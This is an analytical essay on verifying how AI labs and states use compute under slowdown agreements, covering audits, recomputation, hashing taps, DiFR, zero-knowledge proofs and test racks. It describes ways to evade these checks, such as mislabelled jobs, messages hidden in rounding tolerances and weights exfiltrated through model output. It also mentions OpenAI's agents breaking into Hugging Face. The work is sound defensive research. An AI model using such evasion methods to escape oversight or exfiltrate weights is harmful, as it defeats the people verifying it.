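Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its compute allocation only for information has little to gain by misreporting it. Once a cap limits its capabilities work, it can make money by recording GPU-hours spent on that work under other categories, so it has a strong incentive to misreport.

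Dean and Larsen identify seven ways of defeating the method. Five affect the stage between the chips and the database, where work can go unlogged or be logged with false details. They worry more about the other two, which are using compute from outside the company and labelling capabilities work as something else. Neither requires anyone to lie outright. A research manager under a cap will find good reasons to regard a project as product development, and hundreds of such judgements can make the figures unreliable. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state that the company is doing neither. They also acknowledge that executives might lie, or that staff might hide work from executives.

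By one estimate, extra auditing measures could keep error at about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. The estimate is based on reasoning about how well those measures would block the known attacks. No company has yet tested the full system against people trying to beat it, so the 6 per cent figure is more a design target than a measured result.

A 6 per cent margin is also large if it refers to a company's total compute. A company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities work, the most the cap allows, could then be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent over the cap. Six per cent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was about 104,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in four weeks, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. Accounts with this margin could show that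 a company had cut capabilities work from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but not that it had refrained from training a particular model.

Measuring the real error rate would mean planting false entries. A company could let a small team disguise some jobs, with the board's knowledge but not the auditor's, and then count how many the auditor found. An auditor who found all of 100 planted jobs could be 95 per cent confident of missing fewer than about 3 per cent of jobs disguised in similar ways. The result would not cover tricks that the team had not thought of, and a determined company may find one. It would still be much better evidence than anything now available.

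### Does every slowdown rule need these accounts?

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on VCAD, even if the plan never mentions compute. For example, a rule that requires certain safeguards must also specify what happens when a company lacks them. Usually the company has to stop some kind of training or research, but it could evade this by continuing the work on compute that nobody is monitoring. The verifier therefore needs to know how all of the compute is being used.

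Lifland gives the example of an internal deployment lag, a rule under which a company would have to wait for a fixed time before its own researchers could use a new model. To check compliance, an auditor has to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, then confirm that no internal job is running the restricted model. The auditor also has to make sure that models released to customers are not being used for research that is passed back to the company, and that the company is not using a rival's model for the same purpose.

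A second part of the argument is what Lifland calls software overhang. If a rule only delays large training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms in small experiments. When the next large run is allowed, it can use all the accumulated improvements at once, or a foreign state may have stolen them in the meantime. Slowing the experiments as well avoids this, but thousands of small experiments are much harder to detect from outside the company than one enormous training run, so an auditor would need the job log.

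The premise that every plan must be able to restrict inputs looks weakest for rules about results. Leicht separates limits on inputs from safety gates, which a developer must pass before going further, and from speed limits on progress. Pachocki's proposal to pace development partly by pretraining loss combines the last two. As Kaplan describes it, no lab would cross an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Checking this seems to require measuring each model, but no accounts of compute use.

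But a company can only be held to limits on models that others know about. Evaluators at METR recently found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration shows up only when the data include models the company had not released. A speed limit that applied only to public models would have missed it. As Lifland persuasively argues, some check is therefore needed that no large model is missing from the list, and compute is a natural place to look.

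However, the argument supports only part of the VCAD proposal. To enforce approval for training runs or a limit on loss, a verifier needs to know that all the chips are accounted for and which of them are training large models, but not whether a safety experiment also improved capabilities. Only a cap on capabilities research depends on that last classification, which is the most disputed part of VCAD. Lifland allows for this in places, calling VCAD "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" for several of the rules and putting overall confidence at medium. Lifland also considers public disclosure optional, as long as the auditor has the figures.

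The Institute for Progress's (IFP) pacing plan falls somewhere in between. IFP would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would face incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into serving customers and building applications, only if it crossed a threshold. An auditor would still have to sort jobs, but would be identifying a narrower category than all capabilities work.

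Leicht has a different objection, that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but look fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen's list of attacks supports this. The AI Futures Project still prefers input limits because the alternatives have their own weakness. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier AI Futures Project plan that already included compute allocation requirements, says that a well-run system based on each company's level of risk would be ideal, since it would, for example, reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient algorithms. But risk assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or botch them more easily than a count of GPU-hours. This is a good reason to start with compute, as long as the count does not come to depend on subjective labels too.

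### What Anthropic has opened to outsiders

Anthropic has voluntarily taken a step towards such accounts. In September 2026 it chose three measurements of its own AI development: compute allocation, how much of the research AI does itself, and how well humans oversee the company's AI agents. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could become a critical lever for slowing down (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company expected its figures to shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace. The figures are therefore a useful baseline, since an auditor who starts only after a cap takes effect can't see what the company was doing before.

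VCAD involves publishing a measurement and then letting someone check it. For the checking, Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to systems, processes and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would also verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei has since proposed making such arrangements compulsory. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers five principles for AI legislation: embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally.

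METR has tried part of the arrangement at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute, which Anthropic broke down by training stage. METR called the access unprecedented.

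The visit shows that a company can let outsiders see detailed compute data without an obvious disaster. But METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research at a company that had invited it in, and was not auditing compute accounts. An auditor under a binding cap would check whether the data were complete, and would have to assume that the company might be hiding some. In eleven weeks, two or three people could interview the staff who run the clusters. Tracing a sample of jobs back to the chips every two weeks at several companies would need a much larger team.

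### What redaction does to public checking

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

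The public evidence supports the conclusion only loosely. It centres on an index that combines benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can check this evidence and might fairly conclude that the acceleration was modest. METR had seen further evidence, which its readers have to take on trust. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, and suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

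Redaction can also hide a disagreement about wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was literally true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

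In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Companies near a cap would face the same temptation when reporting their compute use. "Below 15 per cent" might mean 8 per cent, or 14.9 with an error of 6 either way. Dean and Larsen's requirement to publish an error estimate with each allocation would make it hard for a company to obscure this difference. Their accounts are also less sensitive than METR's subject matter, because half a dozen percentages reveal little about how to build a better model. But the evidence behind those percentages includes the job names, datasets and split between kinds of training that a rival would most like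 to see, so the public would get only a table and the auditor's assurance that it is accurate.

METR's terms offer a partial remedy. Anthropic could remove information, but it could not stop METR from saying so, or from stating whether a finding depended heavily on what was removed. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An equivalent right for auditors of compute accounts would let them tell the public that, say, a tenth of the research jobs had descriptions too vague to classify, without naming any of those jobs.

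### Who pays the auditor

If the public has to trust the auditor, it needs to know what the auditor depends on. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free tokens for using Anthropic's models and used most of them for data analysis. The same issue arose on a larger scale when METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI had paid for.

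Accepting computing from the company is less compromising than accepting a fee, since an evaluator can't pay its staff in tokens. But an investigation that needs $400,000 of computing from the company under investigation can't easily continue if the company objects. Embedded evaluators depend even more on access, because they work at the company's invitation and may not be invited back if they embarrass it, whoever pays the bills. Financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine, but the law requires public companies to be audited, so a company unhappy with its auditor must still hire another.

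METR's conduct so far is reassuring, because it published its doubts about the early warning threshold and told readers how much Anthropic had removed. Anthropic's plan to admit several organisations would also help, because a company would find it harder to shut out all of them over one unwelcome finding. Both safeguards depend on companies choosing to cooperate, and the companies that most need an audit may choose not to.

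California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, which could give auditors a standing that doesn't depend on the companies they audit. Dean and Larsen hope a cap will take effect in January 2027, so the auditors of the first compute accounts would probably have to start work without certification.

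## Checking a declared workload by recording and recomputing it

An auditor who doubts a company's description of a job can run part of the job again. Suppose the company says a rack spent the night answering customers' questions. Given the same questions and the same model, a second machine should produce the same answers. If the company had used the rack to train a model instead, it would have to make up the answers, and they should not match the second machine's.

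This check needs a record that the company can't alter afterwards, and a place to rerun the work without revealing the model or the customers' data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how to provide both. MIRI is a non-profit that wants an international agreement to restrict AI training. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the prover and the verifier are rival states with the world's best hackers. The equipment would attach to existing AI servers and should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

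Cankaya doubts that totals like those in company accounts would stop a state determined to cheat. For example, an agreement might allow only approved models to run, but the share of compute spent on inference does not show which models ran. The design therefore captures enough evidence to identify every pass through a model.

### From the network tap to the verdict

The prover first groups its AI servers inside a perimeter that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. For inference, the perimeter could enclose a few hundred chips. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic, including customers' questions, the model's answers and any files that operators load. Taps are a familiar technology, and Deutsche Börse used 60 of them in Frankfurt to record and timestamp its exchange's traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* credits the firms Ulyssean and Amodo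 with prototype taps for AI hardware.

The tap then turns each group of data packets into a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the data. Changing even one bit of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same one, so the hash commits the prover to the original data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job.

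Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The delay helps because the verifier can examine old records with new software, and a cheating prover would have to anticipate what that software might detect.

The prover feeds the requested data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. Machines there confirm that the data matches the hashes, reassemble it into questions and answers, and rerun the declared computation. They also check whether the agreement allows the model and the way the prover used it. Only a verdict in an agreed format leaves the facility. An information barrier works similarly in weapons inspections, letting inspectors learn whether a warhead is genuine without seeing its design. If every check passes, the verdict might be just a list of the hashes that passed.

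A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash has failed the challenge. A recomputed answer that differs from the recorded one is more ambiguous, because a false declaration, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit could have caused it. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but excusing every fault means cheats can pass off false declarations as faults. Cankaya therefore wants tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

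### Which machines each side has to trust

Cankaya advises against trying to build a chip that both sides trust, though one would make all this simpler. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A state could not be sure that a rival's chip was free of such sabotage.

Each side relies on its own computers to check the other's, and both sides inspect a few simple parts that do no computing. One is the optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused so that light from one enters both. Another is the data diode, which lets a signal travel in only one direction.

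The verifier supplies the tap because it has to know that the tap hashes all the traffic. The tap might leak the prover's secrets along with the hashes, so a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover recalculates the hashes from its own data to confirm that they are correct. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its signal, so the signal passes through the prover's gateway, which converts it to electricity and back and sends it on at different times. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the gateway has not changed the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same principle and estimates that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

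| Part of the system | What the verifier relies on | What the prover relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | The tap it supplied, and guards who watch the cabling | Its own copy of everything the tap sends |
| Stored records | Hashes fixed before it chose the sample | Keeping the data inside its own building |
| Sealed facility | Its own machine, which must agree with the others | One-way links, and a gateway on the way out |
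| Verdict | A copy showing that the gateway changed nothing | An agreed format with no room for hidden messages |

The sealed facility would contain at least three sets of machines: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the facility unless they agreed. Each set would also have to rerun large AI models, which takes chips too complex for even their owner to trust fully. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple device give the powerful chip the inputs but not the output that the prover claimed, then compare the chip's output with the claimed one. Because the chip never receives the claimed output, it can't fake a match even if it is compromised.

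This method still requires some trust. A machine could be rigged to cause a disagreement, and whether it does so reveals one bit of information to the outside, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Both sides also depend on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that nobody bypasses a tap or carries a disk out of the building.

### How many records to check

The verifier can afford to recompute only a small fraction of the records. If a fraction f of them is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one is

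P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of records are false and 300 are checked, P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The formula does not include the total number of records, so as long as there are far more records than checks, 300 checks give the same assurance for a thousand chips as for a million.

The formula assumes that the prover fixes the records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, and that it cannot influence the choice. The records must cover all the traffic, because sampling cannot detect traffic on an untapped cable. Every check of a false record must also detect that it is false. If only half of them do, the effective value of f halves and the chance of detection falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

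A clean result also limits only the share of false records, and a small share can be a lot of compute. One per cent of the work of 100,000 H100s over three months is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Repeated audits make a lasting violation much easier to detect. A verifier that makes 300 checks a day will make 27,000 during a three-month violation, and even if only 0.01 per cent of records are false, it has a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one.

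The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a technical fault, a single audit of 300 records has a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm, and three months of daily audits would raise about 27, or two a week. A pilot would have to measure this rate, because states would soon abandon a system that produced false alarms that often.

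Cankaya considers sampling sufficient because a state bound by an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret. Unlike an open attacker, who can try again after each failure, a state that cheats covertly loses once a single attempt is discovered. The chance of detection can be well below 100 per cent, as long as that chance multiplied by the state's loss from exposure exceeds what it hopes to gain.

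### Why an honest recomputation can differ

Recomputing an answer is difficult because two runs of the same model can produce different text, even when the operator is honest. Chips round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

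In a language model, a difference this small can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always took the most likely token.

DiFR handles this by measuring how far an answer departs from the expected one. Language models normally choose each token partly at random. Under DiFR, the provider must use a random seed that the verifier knows, so that both add the same random numbers to the model's scores for the possible tokens. The verifier runs the question and the whole recorded answer through its own copy of the model and finds the token with the highest total at each position. If the recorded token matches, the difference is zero. Otherwise,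 the difference is the gap between the two tokens' totals, up to a fixed maximum. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the experiments, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect when a provider secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, which saves money but can reduce quality. After 300 tokens, the scores separated compressed models from uncompressed ones almost perfectly. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the honest providers used a mixture of chips. For one model running on both A100s and H200s, ordinary differences between the chips partly masked a small increase in the randomness of the model's output.

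A cheat could also hide a message or a small amount of extra work within the rounding differences that such a tolerance accepts. Cankaya therefore asks in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) whether the verifier could demand an exact match. The paper won a best paper award at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

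Cankaya ran models repeatedly on several kinds of Nvidia chip, using two popular inference programs without any special settings. Under the same conditions, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. All other apparent randomness came from differences in the conditions. For example, one major update to Nvidia's software changed the values inside a model by 1 to 5 per cent.

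To reproduce a result exactly, the verifier needs to know the type of chip, the model's weights, how the prover divided the model between chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handled together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number for each pass through the model.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates, on an ordinary processor, every rounding step in an Nvidia GPU. In a test on the attention layer of a model with 4 billion parameters, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values correctly. Imitation is slow, so the verifier would check only a sample of responses. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 responses a day for a much larger model would take at least 30 powerful server processors, or about three without the overhead of imitation.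 If one record in a thousand were false, that many checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

Exact matching also gives the verifier a clue about work that the prover left out, because adding undeclared requests to a batch can change the rounding in the declared ones. Cankaya found that this effect disappeared when models were processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, but remained when they were generating answers. Some developers now use software that makes results independent of batch size, which removes the clue. An agreement might have to forbid such software, even though it makes recomputation easier.

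A matching answer doesn't show how much compute the prover used to produce it, and Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could exaggerate the amount. So the verifier still needs to measure utilisation on known jobs.

### Why training is harder to check

Cankaya's exact matches cover only inference. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips work out how to adjust each weight, and a step that combines these adjustments across the cluster. Common software for both steps adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and some leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, found that a fixed order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. When developers split individual layers between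 chips, as they often do for larger models, the existing fixed-order settings cut the speed of communication between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

Each training step also starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To check one step, the verifier needs the weights before and after it, the data, and the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights alone take 810 gigabytes, so storing the weights from 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this modest compared with the storage that large clusters already have. But a training run has far more than 100 steps, so the prover would have to keep occasional snapshots and recompute the steps in between.

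The taps are also harder to place for training. An inference pod can handle a request by itself and send out a few kilobytes of text, but all the chips in a training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Either the perimeter must enclose the entire cluster, or the taps must handle the much faster internal network, probably by recording random samples.

Researchers have tried several ways around these problems. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method, saves intermediate states and recomputes the intervals with the largest weight changes. *OVIG* (2026) warns that many such checks reduce each interval to a single measure of distance, so someone cheating can exploit the tolerance, especially over long intervals. Its method instead compares gradients, the adjustments to the weights computed from the data, and allows for the differences that hardware produces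 even when no one is cheating.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that takes a fingerprint of the weights after every update and reruns a random sample of updates. The fingerprint at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, so a trainer can't easily swap in different weights between them. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by up to 19 per cent and used up to 11 per cent more memory. That overhead is reasonable for the intended use, which is proving to other scientists that a result is genuine. For a treaty, the trust assumption is a bigger obstacle than the overhead. To keep the overhead down, the practical version relies on disguised software that runs on the trainer's own machine, and a rival state would be unwise to assume, as the system does, that the trainer can't forge the software's output.

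If an agreement limits a cluster to inference, the verifier may not have to verify any training. The verifier can then require all outgoing traffic to match recomputed inference, and treat anything that doesn't match as suspicious.

### Measuring what recomputation cannot explain

A covert training run achieves little if its results can't leave the cluster. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at ICML in 2026, bases a verification scheme on this. The prover's machines sit behind a device that records commitments to all their traffic. From time to time, the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The worse the prediction, the more information from undeclared work the output could contain.

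Information theory offers a way to measure that room. If the permitted computation gave the actual token a probability p, the unexplained information in that token is

−log₂ p bits

A token contains zero unexplained bits if the computation predicted it with certainty, and one bit if it was one of two equally likely tokens. These bits add up to a total, S, for the whole output. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most 2ˢ outputs can each have a probability of 2⁻ˢ or more. A prover who secretly chooses among those outputs can therefore send at most S bits.

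As an example, take a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Without any checks, each token could carry 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Now suppose recomputation gives one token a probability of 98 per cent and two alternatives 1 per cent each, which is roughly the level of agreement that Karvonen and colleagues observed. The average unexplained information in honest output is then

0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 6.64 ≈ 0.16 bits per token

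With checking, a million tokens could hide about 20 kilobytes, compared with 2.1 megabytes without it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, come to 8 × 10¹² bits. Hiding them in text would take about 5 × 10¹³ tokens with checking, instead of 4.7 × 10¹¹. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, handles around 2 × 10¹² tokens a day, according to figures that Cankaya cites. At that volume, stealing the weights would take 25 days instead of less than six hours.

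The shared seed in DiFR is important because a prover that can choose its own random numbers can hide a bit in every close call between two tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of recomputation against an attacker who hides stolen weights in a model's answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the information that could escape to under 0.5 per cent. Requiring an exact match would reduce it to almost nothing, at least in the outputs that the verifier checks.

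These limits work much better for weights than for research results. A team that secretly compares two training methods needs only one bit of output to learn which was better. Twenty kilobytes could hold the results of thousands of experiments. A limit on unexplained output could stop a state from removing a secretly trained model, but not from using monitored chips to improve its algorithms. Verifying an agreement meant to slow AI research would also require showing that the chips had no spare capacity for such experiments.

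Data might also leave by routes other than the cables, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply. Cankaya thinks shielding and deliberate noise can keep this leakage below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate it. At one kilobit per second, leaking the trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, while leaking a 30-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take four minutes.

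### Three ways to keep secrets during recomputation

Recomputation requires weights, code and customers' conversations, which are what the prover most wants to protect. The ICML proposal offers three ways to protect them.

| Method | Who handles the secrets | What the verifier has to rely on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover recomputes inside the verifier's enclosure | Only the prover's machines | An enclosure that admits nothing except the declared inputs | The verifier can't be sure which program ran |
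| The verifier recomputes inside the prover's enclosure | The verifier's machines | Its own machines | Even a tiny leak could reveal a secret |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the prover's machines | Mathematics, and a complete description of the computation | Cost |

In the first arrangement, the prover's machine has to reproduce the output while cut off from the outside world. If it succeeds using only the recorded inputs, those inputs explain the output, whatever program the machine ran. This limits hidden messages but does not establish that the program was an approved model.

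The second arrangement lets the verifier see what its machine is running, so it can support rules about which models and uses to allow. The prover takes on more of the risk, because a machine that belongs to a rival is reading its secrets. A leak of even a few bits from that machine could matter, whereas a kilobit per second might be tolerable from a hall of monitored servers. Such a facility might be as small as three racks, which would make it practical to guard closely. Cankaya's sealed facility combines the two arrangements, because each side supplies its own machines and the two sets have to agree.

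A zero-knowledge proof requires neither enclosure. The prover writes the computation as a set of equations and commits to all the values in it. It then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. The verifier learns that the declared computation produced the output, but learns nothing about the weights. *ReplayAudit* adds the condition that the equations must describe the whole computation, since a proof reveals nothing about omitted steps.

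The verifier can check such a proof in seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes on an A100. Proving a fine-tuning step that trains only a small add-on to a model takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. AI chips are fast because they use short, approximate numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on much longer ones. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, which the prover has to process one layer at a time.

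Newer systems may be much faster. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company had not said by mid-August 2026 which proof method it used, so a verifier could not judge how easily someone might forge a proof.

Even the slower speed may be good enough, because the prover only needs to produce proofs for the records that the verifier picks. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs running a model with 13 billion parameters. If the prover set aside 100 of them for proofs, they could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 GPUs for the same assurance, if the compute needed for proofs keeps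 growing with the square root of model size. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it uses the time for 2,048 tokens, while the average request in the OpenRouter data is about 6,000 tokens long. Still, proofs that needed three or four times as much compute would take up less than 2 per cent of the fleet.

Most current proof systems also convert the model to exact arithmetic first, so they prove a close copy of the chip's computation, without its rounding errors. The copy is accurate enough for a statistical test like DiFR, but it can't match the original results exactly.

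Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to remove this mismatch and extend the proofs to training. In their scheme, the trainer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure in advance, and taps record the traffic between servers. The trainer then proves randomly chosen parts of the run, using the chip's own arithmetic. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, excluding the cost of the proofs, and that a proof of concept could be ready in about three years. Baker and colleagues had put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. Most of the difference comes from checking samples instead of the whole run. The scheme is still mostly a proposal, with 13 open problems. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which account for a good deal of current frontier training.

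### Building the checks into the chip

All these methods monitor AI chips from the outside. The main alternative, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), places a second processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor the chip's work directly and could block anything that broke an agreed rule. It could also keep a log that the owner couldn't alter, which current chips lack.

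Such a processor could prevent a violation, whereas recomputation only discovers one afterwards. It could also monitor traffic between neighbouring chips that never reaches a network tap. But both sides would have to trust the same processor, and Cankaya doubts that rival states can. An open design would make them less dependent on a single manufacturer, but it would take longer because governments would first have to agree on it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years to reach data centres. Taps and sealed facilities could be ready much sooner and would work with chips already in use, so they are the more realistic choice for a pilot in the next few years.

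## Test racks and what they would have to show

Two companies are now fitting verification equipment to real AI servers. Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200s, which are H100s with more memory. Network taps will record the rack's traffic, and DiFR will compare the recorded answers with recomputed ones. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a different trial on two servers inside a research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users.

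| | Amodo | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One rack of H200s | Two servers with eight H100s each |
| Host | Not stated | A government-funded research institute in Europe, not named |
| Funder | Not stated | The host's government funds the institute; the source of Lucid's own money is not stated |
| Main evidence | Recorded traffic and recomputation | Signed hardware records, power readings and network measurements |
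| Who attacks it | Not stated | A red team directed by the institute |
| Stage | Under construction | Starting, with 18 months to run |
| Results for the whole system | None reported | None reported |

### How Lucid's testbed would work

Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. A small control card starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's built-in software and gives the machine an identity that inspectors can tie to a physical place. It also signs the power readings. Trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas inside the processors, sign a statement of the software and model in use. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic. A separate computer in the cluster then compares these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the one before, so nobody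 can remove one without detection.

Unlike Amodo's system, Lucid's never stores the full traffic. That saves storage and protects customers, but a verifier who becomes suspicious later has no recorded conversation to recompute. The design also relies on trusted execution environments, and researchers have already broken the one on the H100. Lucid uses several overlapping mechanisms so that one breach is not enough to defeat the system. It also plans to build recomputation prototypes on its partners' clusters.

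The best feature of the project is that the institute, not Lucid, writes the test plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts and will publish the results even if the system fails. The red team will try to break the system by forging the signed statements, faking power readings, smuggling data through the network, swapping the memory chips that hold a server's basic software, and tampering with the hardware directly.

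Lucid's targets are less impressive. Its system should use power readings to estimate the amount of computation on H100s to within 10 per cent. It should also detect GPUs moved without permission and network traffic above an approved level, and Lucid should fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find. Only the first target has a number, and none limits false alarms. A 10 per cent margin is also generous. If the system always undercounted by 10 per cent, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough to finish a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under eight weeks at 40 per cent utilisation.

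### What researchers have measured so far

The results so far come from tests of individual components. Kimpson tested a supply-current monitor on a single GPU, where it had to find prohibited training that alternated with declared inference. It detected all 188 such episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, so its miss rate for this form of evasion is probably below 1.6 per cent. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of compliant work.

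Test-rack results provide much less evidence about tricks that nobody tried. One programmer had an AI model write a training routine that controlled its own power draw by splitting the arithmetic into narrow and wide blocks, which drew about 100 and 250 watts respectively. The power trace formed a recognisable outline of a reclining man while the network went on learning. An operator could presumably use the same method to make training look like inference, though the trace would still have to get past Kimpson's monitor.

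The evidence for whole sites is simulated. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) generates its power traces from a mathematical model because real ones were not available. The simulated site runs one dominant workload alongside smaller training jobs. Simulation is a sensible way to compare detection methods, but a trial would have to supply real traces.

The least developed work is turning components into secure installed systems. Amodo's review of the field, as Lucid summarises it, finds significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation. It rates the security of the recomputation servers, assurance that taps are properly installed, and physical security as not on track. At the time of the review, nobody had started testing a recomputation system's security by attacking it.

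### A gateway for the edge of the data centre

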